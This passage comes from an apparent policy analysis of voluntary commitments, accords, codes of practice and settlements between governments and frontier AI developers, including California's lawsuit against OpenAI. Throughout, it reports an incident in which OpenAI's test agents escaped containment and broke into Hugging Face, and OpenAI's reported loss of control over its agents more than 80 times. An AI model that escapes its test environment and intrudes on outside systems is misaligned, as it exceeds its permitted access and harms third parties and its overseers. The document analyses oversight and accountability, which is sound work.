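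Twelve negotiated rules are too few to settle the argument. If each had the same one-in-four chance of a lawsuit as other rules, six or more of the twelve would still be challenged in court about one time in twenty. Agencies also choose which rules to negotiate, so the record is worse than it looks if they choose the easiest ones and better if they choose the most disputed. The dispute over speed depends on how one counts a few slow cases.

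Negotiation does not seem to be a reliable way to prevent conflict. Kerwin and Langbein (1995) studied eight EPA negotiations, including one on wood-burning stoves, and seven ended successfully. But groups that did not take part can still sue, and participants can disagree about what they signed. Negotiation also gives participants a new issue to fight over, which is whether the agency's final rule matches the deal.

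### When it makes sense to negotiate

The most obvious argument for negotiating is speed. A government and one company can sign an agreement within weeks, while the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took two years to become enforceable. The record of negotiated rulemaking suggests that this speed comes largely from having only two parties, since talks that include every affected group can take about as long as ordinary rulemaking.

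Negotiation can also bring out information. A company may tell an official about a weakness in its systems if it expects help fixing it, but hide the same weakness from an agency looking for grounds for a fine. But the official cannot rely only on what the company volunteers, since the company will tend to leave out whatever would weaken its bargaining position.

Flexibility matters more in AI than in most industries, and negotiated limits are easier to change than laws. If a new model makes a containment test useless, the company and the government can agree on a replacement in a meeting, while a legislature might need a year. But the company can also ask to drop a test for bad reasons, and an official who wants to keep relations friendly may find it easier to agree.

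The strongest argument for negotiating is that an agreement can cover what no law does. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers a model that a developer is still testing, but a government could ask the developer to let outside experts inspect those tests anyway. If no law is likely in the next few years, the public gives up little by signing an agreement. With *p* at 0.05 in the first example, waiting is worth only 7.5. When *p* is that low, the company will not concede much out of fear of a law, but it may agree to more to protect its reputation or because it shares the government's worry. AI developers made promises to several governments before any of the binding rules took effect.

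However, breaking an agreement carries no legal penalty. The government's main recourse is to threaten a law again, which may be hard after an election or once public anger has faded. An expiry date would help, because the company would have to show results to get a renewal. So would a bill that legislators keep ready to pass if an outside checker finds that the company has broken the agreement.

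People outside the negotiation have no such recourse. In the model, the government counts everything the law would be worth to the public. A real official may count less of it, perhaps because her department uses the company's software or because she wants an announcement before an election. She might then accept an agreement worth 20 when waiting was worth 45. Hugging Face would have had no say in an agreement between OpenAI and a government, and might not have known its terms.

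An official can also abuse a threat. She might hint at a harsh law to make a company close a critic's account or hire a political ally, which no statute could openly require. A court can review a law or a fine, but it has much less to examine when a company gives in after a private conversation. Publishing every agreement and letting outsiders comment before anyone signs would make lenient deals and improper demands easier to spot, but it would sacrifice some of the speed and frankness that make negotiation attractive.

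## Voluntary agreements with AI developers and how far they were kept

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House about how they would develop AI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024 (White House, 2024). Musk's xAI did not sign. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the first major commitments that leading AI companies made to governments, and examines how far the companies kept them.

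### The White House commitments of 2023

The companies promised to test their models for dangers, using both their own staff and outside experts, and to work towards sharing what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four promises, meant to earn public trust, were to label AI-made images and audio, report what models can and cannot do, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

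The July version of the promises applied only to models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's best model. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

The White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done, which Wang and colleagues call a key design flaw. Only the commitment on public reporting required a company to publish anything, and breaking a commitment carried no penalty. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had built on the commitments, but left the commitments in place. This is weak evidence that they were durable, since keeping them required nothing of the new administration or the companies.

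It is also hard to say which promise OpenAI broke when its agents got into Hugging Face. None of the eight promises covers containing a model during a test. The closest is the promise to test for dangerous hacking skills, which OpenAI was doing.

### Scoring the companies

Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 smaller ones, using the commitments' own wording. For each item, they gave a company one point if it had published enough to show that it was doing what it had promised, and none otherwise. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item and agreed on 363 (about 76 per cent). The whole team then discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as a promise of "protecting children".

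The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table gives the scores of the four frontier developers that signed.

| Promise | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangers | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Sharing information | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
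| Guarding model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 23% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| All eight promises | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% | 53% |

The weakest area was the security of model weights, which matters because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The paper gives two averages for this promise, 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, and either would put it last. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but the table of scores gives it full marks, and those three points would account exactly for the difference between the averages.

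Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half of them got zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

A zero does not show that a company broke its word, because it may have kept a promise without publishing the evidence. Some companies have a good reason for silence about security, since a detailed account of how they protect their weights could help a thief. If a company keeps a share *k* of its promises and documents a share *d* of those it keeps, then

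score = *k* × *d*

A company would score 53 per cent if it kept 80 per cent of its promises and documented two thirds of those, or if it kept 53 per cent and documented them all. In the earlier bargaining example, the public was better off waiting for a law unless the company delivered at least 80 per cent of what it promised. An average score of 53 per cent therefore does not show whether the 2023 deal was worth having.

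The scores can also be too generous. A company can earn a point from its own documents alone, even if no outsider has checked them. Companies that make no images or audio could get all four points for labelling such content. All 30 items also count equally, so a programme to teach students about AI earns as much as one to catch employees who steal model weights.

Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed a company's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged about 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments than the second group's. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had asked the first seven about their progress, and six replied. She found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information,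 which broadly agrees with the scores.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report some time after making voluntary commitments, for example six months later, explaining what they did about each one and whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its commitments alongside its actions. Such a page makes it easier to question a company, though the company is still assessing its own compliance.

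### The Seoul commitments and a withdrawn pledge

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. This group was more international, with Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China, and it included xAI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

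These frameworks go further than anything in the 2023 commitments because the companies agreed in advance to conditions under which they would stop. But each company chooses its own thresholds and does most of the measuring. Outsiders can see whether a framework exists, but they can rarely tell whether a model has crossed one of its thresholds. The voluntary commitments carry no penalty if a company continues anyway, though California's SB 53 has since given the frameworks some legal force.

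A company can also change the framework. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if one developer stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

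This is a reasonable argument, and Dawson and Segerson's two polluting firms faced a similar problem. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping would hurt the company, which is when the new policy allows it to continue. Anthropic also largely judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, using information about its unreleased models that outsiders do not have.

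Anthropic changed its policy openly, which is better than quietly ignoring it. But no government had to agree to the change, and nobody had to judge whether the new policy was compatible with Anthropic's promises in Seoul. A law would not necessarily have prevented the change, since SB 53 also allows such changes.

### Letting the government test models

A government that can test a model itself does not have to rely on the company's documents. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The memoranda let the institute use the companies' models directly to assess risks. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

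These agreements let officials learn more about a model than the others described so far, but they do not let officials stop a release. A company that dislikes the results can also stop cooperating, so the institutes have to choose between publishing a harsh report and keeping their access to the next model.

Trump extended voluntary testing on 2 June 2026 with an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The order also directed federal agencies to strengthen their cyber defences, with deadlines of 30 and 60 days. The administration contrasted its approach with Biden's, but Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes the voluntary framework as a continuation of the 2023 commitments, with more emphasis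 on cybersecurity and national security.

An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review window. Trump delayed signing that version after pushback from the industry and from investors, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to a consultant cited by PPC Land (2026). The signed order allowed 30 days. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google welcomed it. The change made the order much easier for them to comply with, though they may also have thought 30 days was enough.

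*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House met Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August to go over its finished voluntary AI framework. Under the framework, a company may submit an advanced model for government testing up to 30 days before its public release. The threshold that determines which models qualify is classified, so the public cannot tell whether a developer has withheld a model that should have been tested.

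By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Testing before release would probably not have prevented the break-in, because most of those agents ran on the unreleased IM1. A review that begins a month before launch is too late to prevent harm that occurs while the developer is still experimenting with a model.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Nvidia and the five leading AI developers. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official name for AI. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and representatives of Microsoft and Palantir attended the White House meeting that day, according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), but none of them signed the accord.

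The text of the accord fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it, including the four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
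2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer fits the events of the summer better than any of the earlier promises, because it applies during training and mentions hacking. Common Dreams reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed incidents by late September. If another developer's agents broke into an outside company, that would clearly violate the first layer.

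The developer would decide what follows from an audit, though. The auditor reports to a committee of the developer's own board, and the accord gives officials and the public no right to see the findings. Illinois will at least require a redacted copy. Business Standard points out that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so it has the same problems as other audits in which the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The committee's independence also depends on who controls the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so a committee there would find it hard to insist on something he opposed.

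Lawyers and former officials have also criticised the wording. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the writer recalls negotiating agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can impose conditions on foreign deals. Those agreements must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" have the four layers. The writer says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The accord uses "will" only for the companies' agreement to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

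This reading is a little too harsh. Near the end, the signatories made a clumsy promise that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it. The bigger problem is telling whether a company has kept that promise. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, Luiza Jarovsky, who writes about AI policy, noted that the accord defines neither "alignment" nor "robust internal controls" and proposes no way to measure them. A company with a small team and a friendly auditor could truthfully claim to have all four layers.

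It is also unclear how much the companies would have to change to follow the accord. They had already taken some of its steps in some form or promised them before, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The outside audit and the board committee are probably the most useful parts, because the 2023 commitments contained neither.

### Self-policing or a law

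Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it. He called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, although courts can usually enforce a constitution. He also promised never to "stifle" AI, because he expects it to bring enormous economic growth and sees a race with China in which there is no second place.

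Some people outside the administration also see merit in moving slowly. Shri Narayanan, a professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Two weeks earlier, Roger Williams, a Republican congressman from Texas, had said in Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'* that the private sector should first have a chance to compete and grow.

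A developer has its own reasons to avoid a disaster and knows its systems better than any official, but its incentive is strongest when the harm would fall on itself or its customers. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that the American people bear the costs of developers' unsafe decisions, and called for legal liability and regulation. Hugging Face is a good example of his point.

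Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Trump's response to the companies' warnings was to rename the technology and "tell the companies developing it to regulate themselves". *Warner Warns AI Risks 'No Longer Theoretical'* (Gatz, 2026) reports that Warner and two other Democratic senators had introduced a bill five days earlier to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Developers of the most advanced models would have to give the board access to the models, including their weights, at least 45 days before release. Companies would also have to report serious incidents.

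Warner worries about swarms of agents taking over a bank's systems or a hospital's, but he told Reuters that predictions of the end of humanity were "over the top". He also had doubts about a bipartisan bill backed by Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, because much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they had happened.

A developer that broke the rules in Warner's bill could pay up to $250,000 per violation per day. A company with annual revenue of $70 billion, the unconfirmed figure used earlier, would make that much in less than two minutes. But a single violation lasting a year could cost $91 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. Access 45 days before release would still have missed IM1. The bill comes closer to addressing the July break-in by calling for standards on securing the environments where developers test models.

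The developers themselves have asked for a law. In June Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, in the essay that proposed a coordinated pace, Amodei wrote, according to Nautilus, that the most effective way to slow development would be to regulate every frontier developer in the United States, with transparency, outside audits and evaluators permanently embedded in the companies. Altman promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators.

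Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, both companies signed an accord that mentions neither slower development nor embedded evaluators. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the industry, pointed out the missing slowdown. A company can want a law and still accept a weak agreement in the meantime, so signing does not prove that the calls for law were insincere. Amodei said at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". A law would also solve the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pledge to pause, because its rivals would have to stop too.

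A less flattering explanation is that companies risk little by asking for a law when Congress is unlikely to pass one, and that a single national law could free them from stricter state rules. It will be easier to judge which explanation is right when the companies have to support or oppose a particular bill with specific penalties.

The threat of a law was weak, which under the bargaining model helps explain why the accord demands so little. On the day of the signing, Trump promised not to restrict AI and senators blocked the bill for mandatory federal review. The signatories did write that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four layers into law, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that this falls short of supporting legislation now. The firm adds that Congress is considering another bill, the FRONTIER Act, with many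 of the same principles.

### Dates for the accord

Members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of all six companies on 3 December 2026, nine weeks after the accord was signed, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord's main steps were given deadlines that day. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls into effect. These controls include monitoring to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the controls.

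The White House chose its verbs with some care. It said the companies "agreed" to the team and the auditor and "committed" to the minimum standards, but only that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which Wang and colleagues could test only by collecting hundreds of documents. On 1 January a reporter can ask each company who its auditor is. It will be harder to find out what the auditor was allowed to see, and to judge whether the minimum standards are adequate, because each company writes its own. If a company has not hired an auditor by that date, the White House can criticize it publicly or ask Congress for a law.

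## Agreements with legal force: codes of practice and settlements

A government can negotiate with a company and still keep the power to punish it. The company may help write the detailed rules under a law that already binds it, or accept conditions so that an authority drops a case or lets a transaction go ahead. Unlike the signatories of the September accord, a company that breaks these commitments can face a fine or a court order.

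### The enforcement pyramid

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out the best-known theory of how to combine persuasion and punishment in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argue that an agency that punishes every breach makes well-meaning companies secretive and resentful, while companies soon take advantage of an agency that only persuades. They therefore recommend that an agency begin with persuasion and become harsher only when a company does not respond.

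Ayres and Braithwaite draw the steps as a pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, because most cases should end there. The levels above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence. Once the company cooperates, the agency moves back down the pyramid.

Suppose a developer's agents escape from a test for an hour and reach an outside server, without doing much damage. The developer reports this to an agency. A proper fix would delay its next model and cost $300 million. The agency asks for the fix, then sends a formal warning, then fines the company $100 million and finally suspends its licence to train new models, which would cost it $2 billion. (No frontier developer needs such a licence today.) If a company that ignores the fine has a 15 per cent chance of suspension, refusing costs it $400 million on average:

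$100 million + 0.15 × $2 billion = $400 million

The fix costs less than the fine, so a company that compares the two will agree to the fix at the first meeting, and the agency never has to fine it.

Without the power to suspend, the agency can fine the developer at most $100 million, so the developer pays and carries on. Without the fine, the agency has to go straight from a letter to a suspension. A court might find that excessive for an escape that harmed nobody, and the developer's customers would object. If the developer puts the chance of suspension at 5 per cent, its expected loss from refusing is again only $100 million, and it ignores the letter. If the agency skips persuasion and fines every escape it hears about, the developer has a reason to stop reporting them.

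The harshest penalty under the US state laws is a modest fine, so regulators have no severe sanction to escalate to. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order a model's withdrawal from the market, though developers may doubt that it would do this to a popular model.

Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), point out that escalating step by step may not be feasible when a single failure could be catastrophic. In such cases, an agency can start with a stricter measure, such as requiring a containment test before training begins. It would lose some goodwill, but that seems better than learning from a disaster.

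Ayres and Braithwaite also saw that officials who keep meeting the same managers may come to share their point of view. As a remedy, they proposed tripartism, which gives a public-interest group a seat in the negotiations and the same information and right to sue as the agency.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the closest equivalent in frontier AI to the lower steps of the pyramid. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage such codes. The office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final Code came out on 10 July 2025,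 more than two months late.

The text became shorter during drafting. The third draft had 18 commitments and the final Code has 12. Ten of those 12 concern safety and security and apply only to models with systemic risk.

The drafters also changed which risks developers have to assess. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the third moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that a code should not narrow what legislators had agreed. The final version names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the protest seems to have had some effect.

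The Code is useful mainly because it makes the Act's vague terms specific. Where the Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", the Code gives developers five days to send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in within about two days of linking its agents to the incident, so the company would have met the five-day deadline. Signatories must also give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They must use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they have searched for evaluators and found none.

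Developers do not have to sign the Code, but the Act applies to them either way. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether they follow the Code. Other developers must prove compliance in their own way and can expect more requests for information. The Commission also takes a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. But signing does not give immunity, because under the Code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If a signatory ignores the Code, any fine would be for breaching the Act rather than for breaking its commitments under the Code.

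OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral had signed the Code by the start of August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. In ordinary talks with an industry, one reluctant company can weaken the terms for everyone, as in Manzini's model. Meta's refusal had less effect because the AI Act would bind it anyway. The Commission could also have written common rules itself if the Code had not been ready in time, so the developers had little to gain by stalling.

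Meta complained mainly that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but warned that the Act and the Code could slow Europe's development of AI and expose trade secrets. The drafters responded to complaints about the burden mostly by cutting commitments and letting developers reuse earlier assessments for similar models. They could also point out that a developer who finds a measure excessive can comply with the Act in another way.

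Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two civil society groups that track lobbying, objected that large developers got special workshops with the drafters while other participants had far fewer chances to speak. The EU's AI Act does give developers the larger role. It lets the AI Office invite them to help draw up a code, while civil society may "support the process", which falls well short of tripartism. The drafters defended their treatment of discrimination by citing the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks specific to the most capable models. This argument has some force, because a small, old model can discriminate too.

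The Future Society, a think tank, criticised the timing of the reports, because developers do not have to send the AI Office a model's report until the model reaches the market. That is a serious weakness, because the office may get no report on an unreleased model like OpenAI's IM1.

Negotiation can resume at more coercive stages of enforcement. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, if the Commission has concerns about a model, the developer can offer safeguards during a structured dialogue. The Commission may then make the offer binding by a formal decision and close the matter. Any proceedings it opens against OpenAI and Anthropic could end this way.

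### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

Two American states gained power over OpenAI, a frontier developer, through charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional business, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. Its original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control.

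The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets there. Either attorney general could have asked a court to stop OpenAI's restructuring. In the bargaining model, *p* is usually the chance that a legislature passes a law, but here it was the chance that a court would enforce an existing one. OpenAI also had a lot to lose, since about half of SoftBank's planned $40 billion investment depended on the restructuring.

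The talks took more than a year. OpenAI gave up its original plan in 2025 and proposed a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control. Such a corporation must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders, but its board normally decides how much weight to give them. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California announced on 28 October 2025 that they would not object. The memorandum of understanding that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI contains these conditions, among others:

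- The nonprofit appoints the new company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year one more director must serve only the nonprofit.
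- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in control of the company or its mission, or to moving either headquarters out of the state.

The safety committee has a more useful power than most bodies that check frontier developers. It oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, and the memorandum promises it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. That wording is broad enough to cover a test like the one in July.

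The committee's weakness is that it belongs to OpenAI. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That control also lasts only while the nonprofit keeps a special class of shares, and the nonprofit's own board decides whether to give them up.

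Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, counted 20 concessions. Its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

The memorandum's first condition is that OpenAI keep its headquarters in California. This makes the company easier for the state to supervise, but it also shows that California was bargaining for jobs and tax revenue as well as safety. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

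### How California can enforce the terms

Under the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The attorney general can hire experts to review major transactions at the nonprofit's expense, and senior managers must be available to meet with his office every quarter. He agreed not to object only on the condition that OpenAI had given him accurate and complete information, so he could argue for reopening the deal if it had not.

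But the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so a court would have to decide the remedy. It does not require outside audits of OpenAI's safety work or reports of particular incidents. Only California and OpenAI are parties to it, so a group that thinks OpenAI has broken a term has to persuade the attorney general to act.

In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit the deal, according to EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026). The coalition cited evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

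The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* graded the company's first year under the terms and found that 9 of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit met the requirement for a second separate director only on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, when it appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He clearly meets Delaware's condition, which requires only a second separate director. He may not meet California's, because its memorandum requires a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025.

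The site also faults OpenAI for removing safety from its mission statement. The Conversation's article, by a scholar of nonprofits, traces the change to a tax form for 2024 that dropped the word "safely". This is not necessarily a breach, because the memorandum protects the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not on a tax form. It is still a bad sign in a company that had just promised to put safety first.

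After the break-in at Hugging Face, California opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, at the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Delaware has also served one, Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

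On 16 November Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company under California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, instead of bringing a dispute under the memorandum. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

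The complaint also says that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If the complaint is right, California still lacked a clear view of OpenAI's tests after a year of promised meetings.

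Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from its risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total will depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 escapes is one violation, the two defendants would pay $400,000 in total, or about three minutes of revenue at $70 billion a year. If each person OpenAI misled is one violation, one million people would bring the total to $5 billion. The California Supreme Court counted violations per person in a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales.

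### Facebook's broken settlement

In a consent order, a company accepts conditions, usually without admitting that it broke the law, and an agency or court makes them binding. The FTC often settles cases this way. It usually cannot seek civil penalties for a first deceptive act, but it can if the company later violates the order.

In November 2011, the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users about privacy. The final order, in August 2012, banned further deception and required users' consent before Facebook shared data more widely than their settings allowed. It also required a privacy programme, with an outside assessment every two years for 20 years.

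Facebook started to break the order within months, according to a complaint the US government filed in 2019. In December 2012 it removed a notice warning users that apps their friends used could also collect their data. PricewaterhouseCoopers, the outside assessor Facebook had hired, did not stop this. It reported that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of users through an app.

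The FTC confirmed its investigation in March 2018, days after newspapers published a former Cambridge Analytica employee's account. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in April 2020. Facebook agreed to the penalty about six and a half years after the first alleged breach but only 16 months after the FTC confirmed its investigation, so most of the delay was in discovering the alleged breaches.

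The 2012 order made the penalty possible because it contained specific promises and the law set a fine for breaking them, which was over $40,000 per violation by 2019. With millions of users affected, the maximum possible fine was far more than Facebook could pay, so it had good reason to settle. The $5 billion was about 9 per cent of its revenue the previous year, three times the share that the AI Act allows. Even so, two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought it did too little to change how Facebook made money.

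The new order gave the FTC more ways to detect violations. Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance personally, and the assessor had to gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers said. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the new order too, this time relying partly on the assessor's findings.

California's memorandum with OpenAI contains specific promises about control of the company, but it sets no penalty for breaking them and provides for no outside assessor. A judgment or settlement in Bonta's lawsuit could add both, along with detailed rules for containing models during tests. Under California's unfair competition law, the penalty for intentionally violating an injunction is at most $6,000 a day for a continuing violation, or about $2.2 million a year. The judge's separate power to hold OpenAI in contempt would be a stronger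 deterrent.

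## The government as customer: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that buys AI can use its contracts to make demands that no legislature has passed into law. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to use this power to remove the last two limits that Anthropic placed on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government blacklisted it. By the end of September, one court had found the blacklisting illegal and another had upheld part of it.

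### Leverage on both sides of a sale

A large customer can ask to inspect what it buys. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new model before the military uses it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials also vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. The European Commission could not demand that kind of access until August 2026. But purchase terms cover only what the government buys, so they would not have applied to an unreleased prototype like OpenAI's IM1.

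The government can also exclude a supplier. Anthropic's main Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year, which the company could afford to lose. It estimated that a full ban, covering every agency and every defence contractor, would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the contract's annual value. Anthropic made this estimate for a lawsuit, so it had a reason to choose a high figure. Still, most of the threat came from the customers the government could scare away, not from its own spending.

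Other suppliers also watch what happens to a company that refuses, so if the government punishes one company severely, it may never have to threaten the rest.

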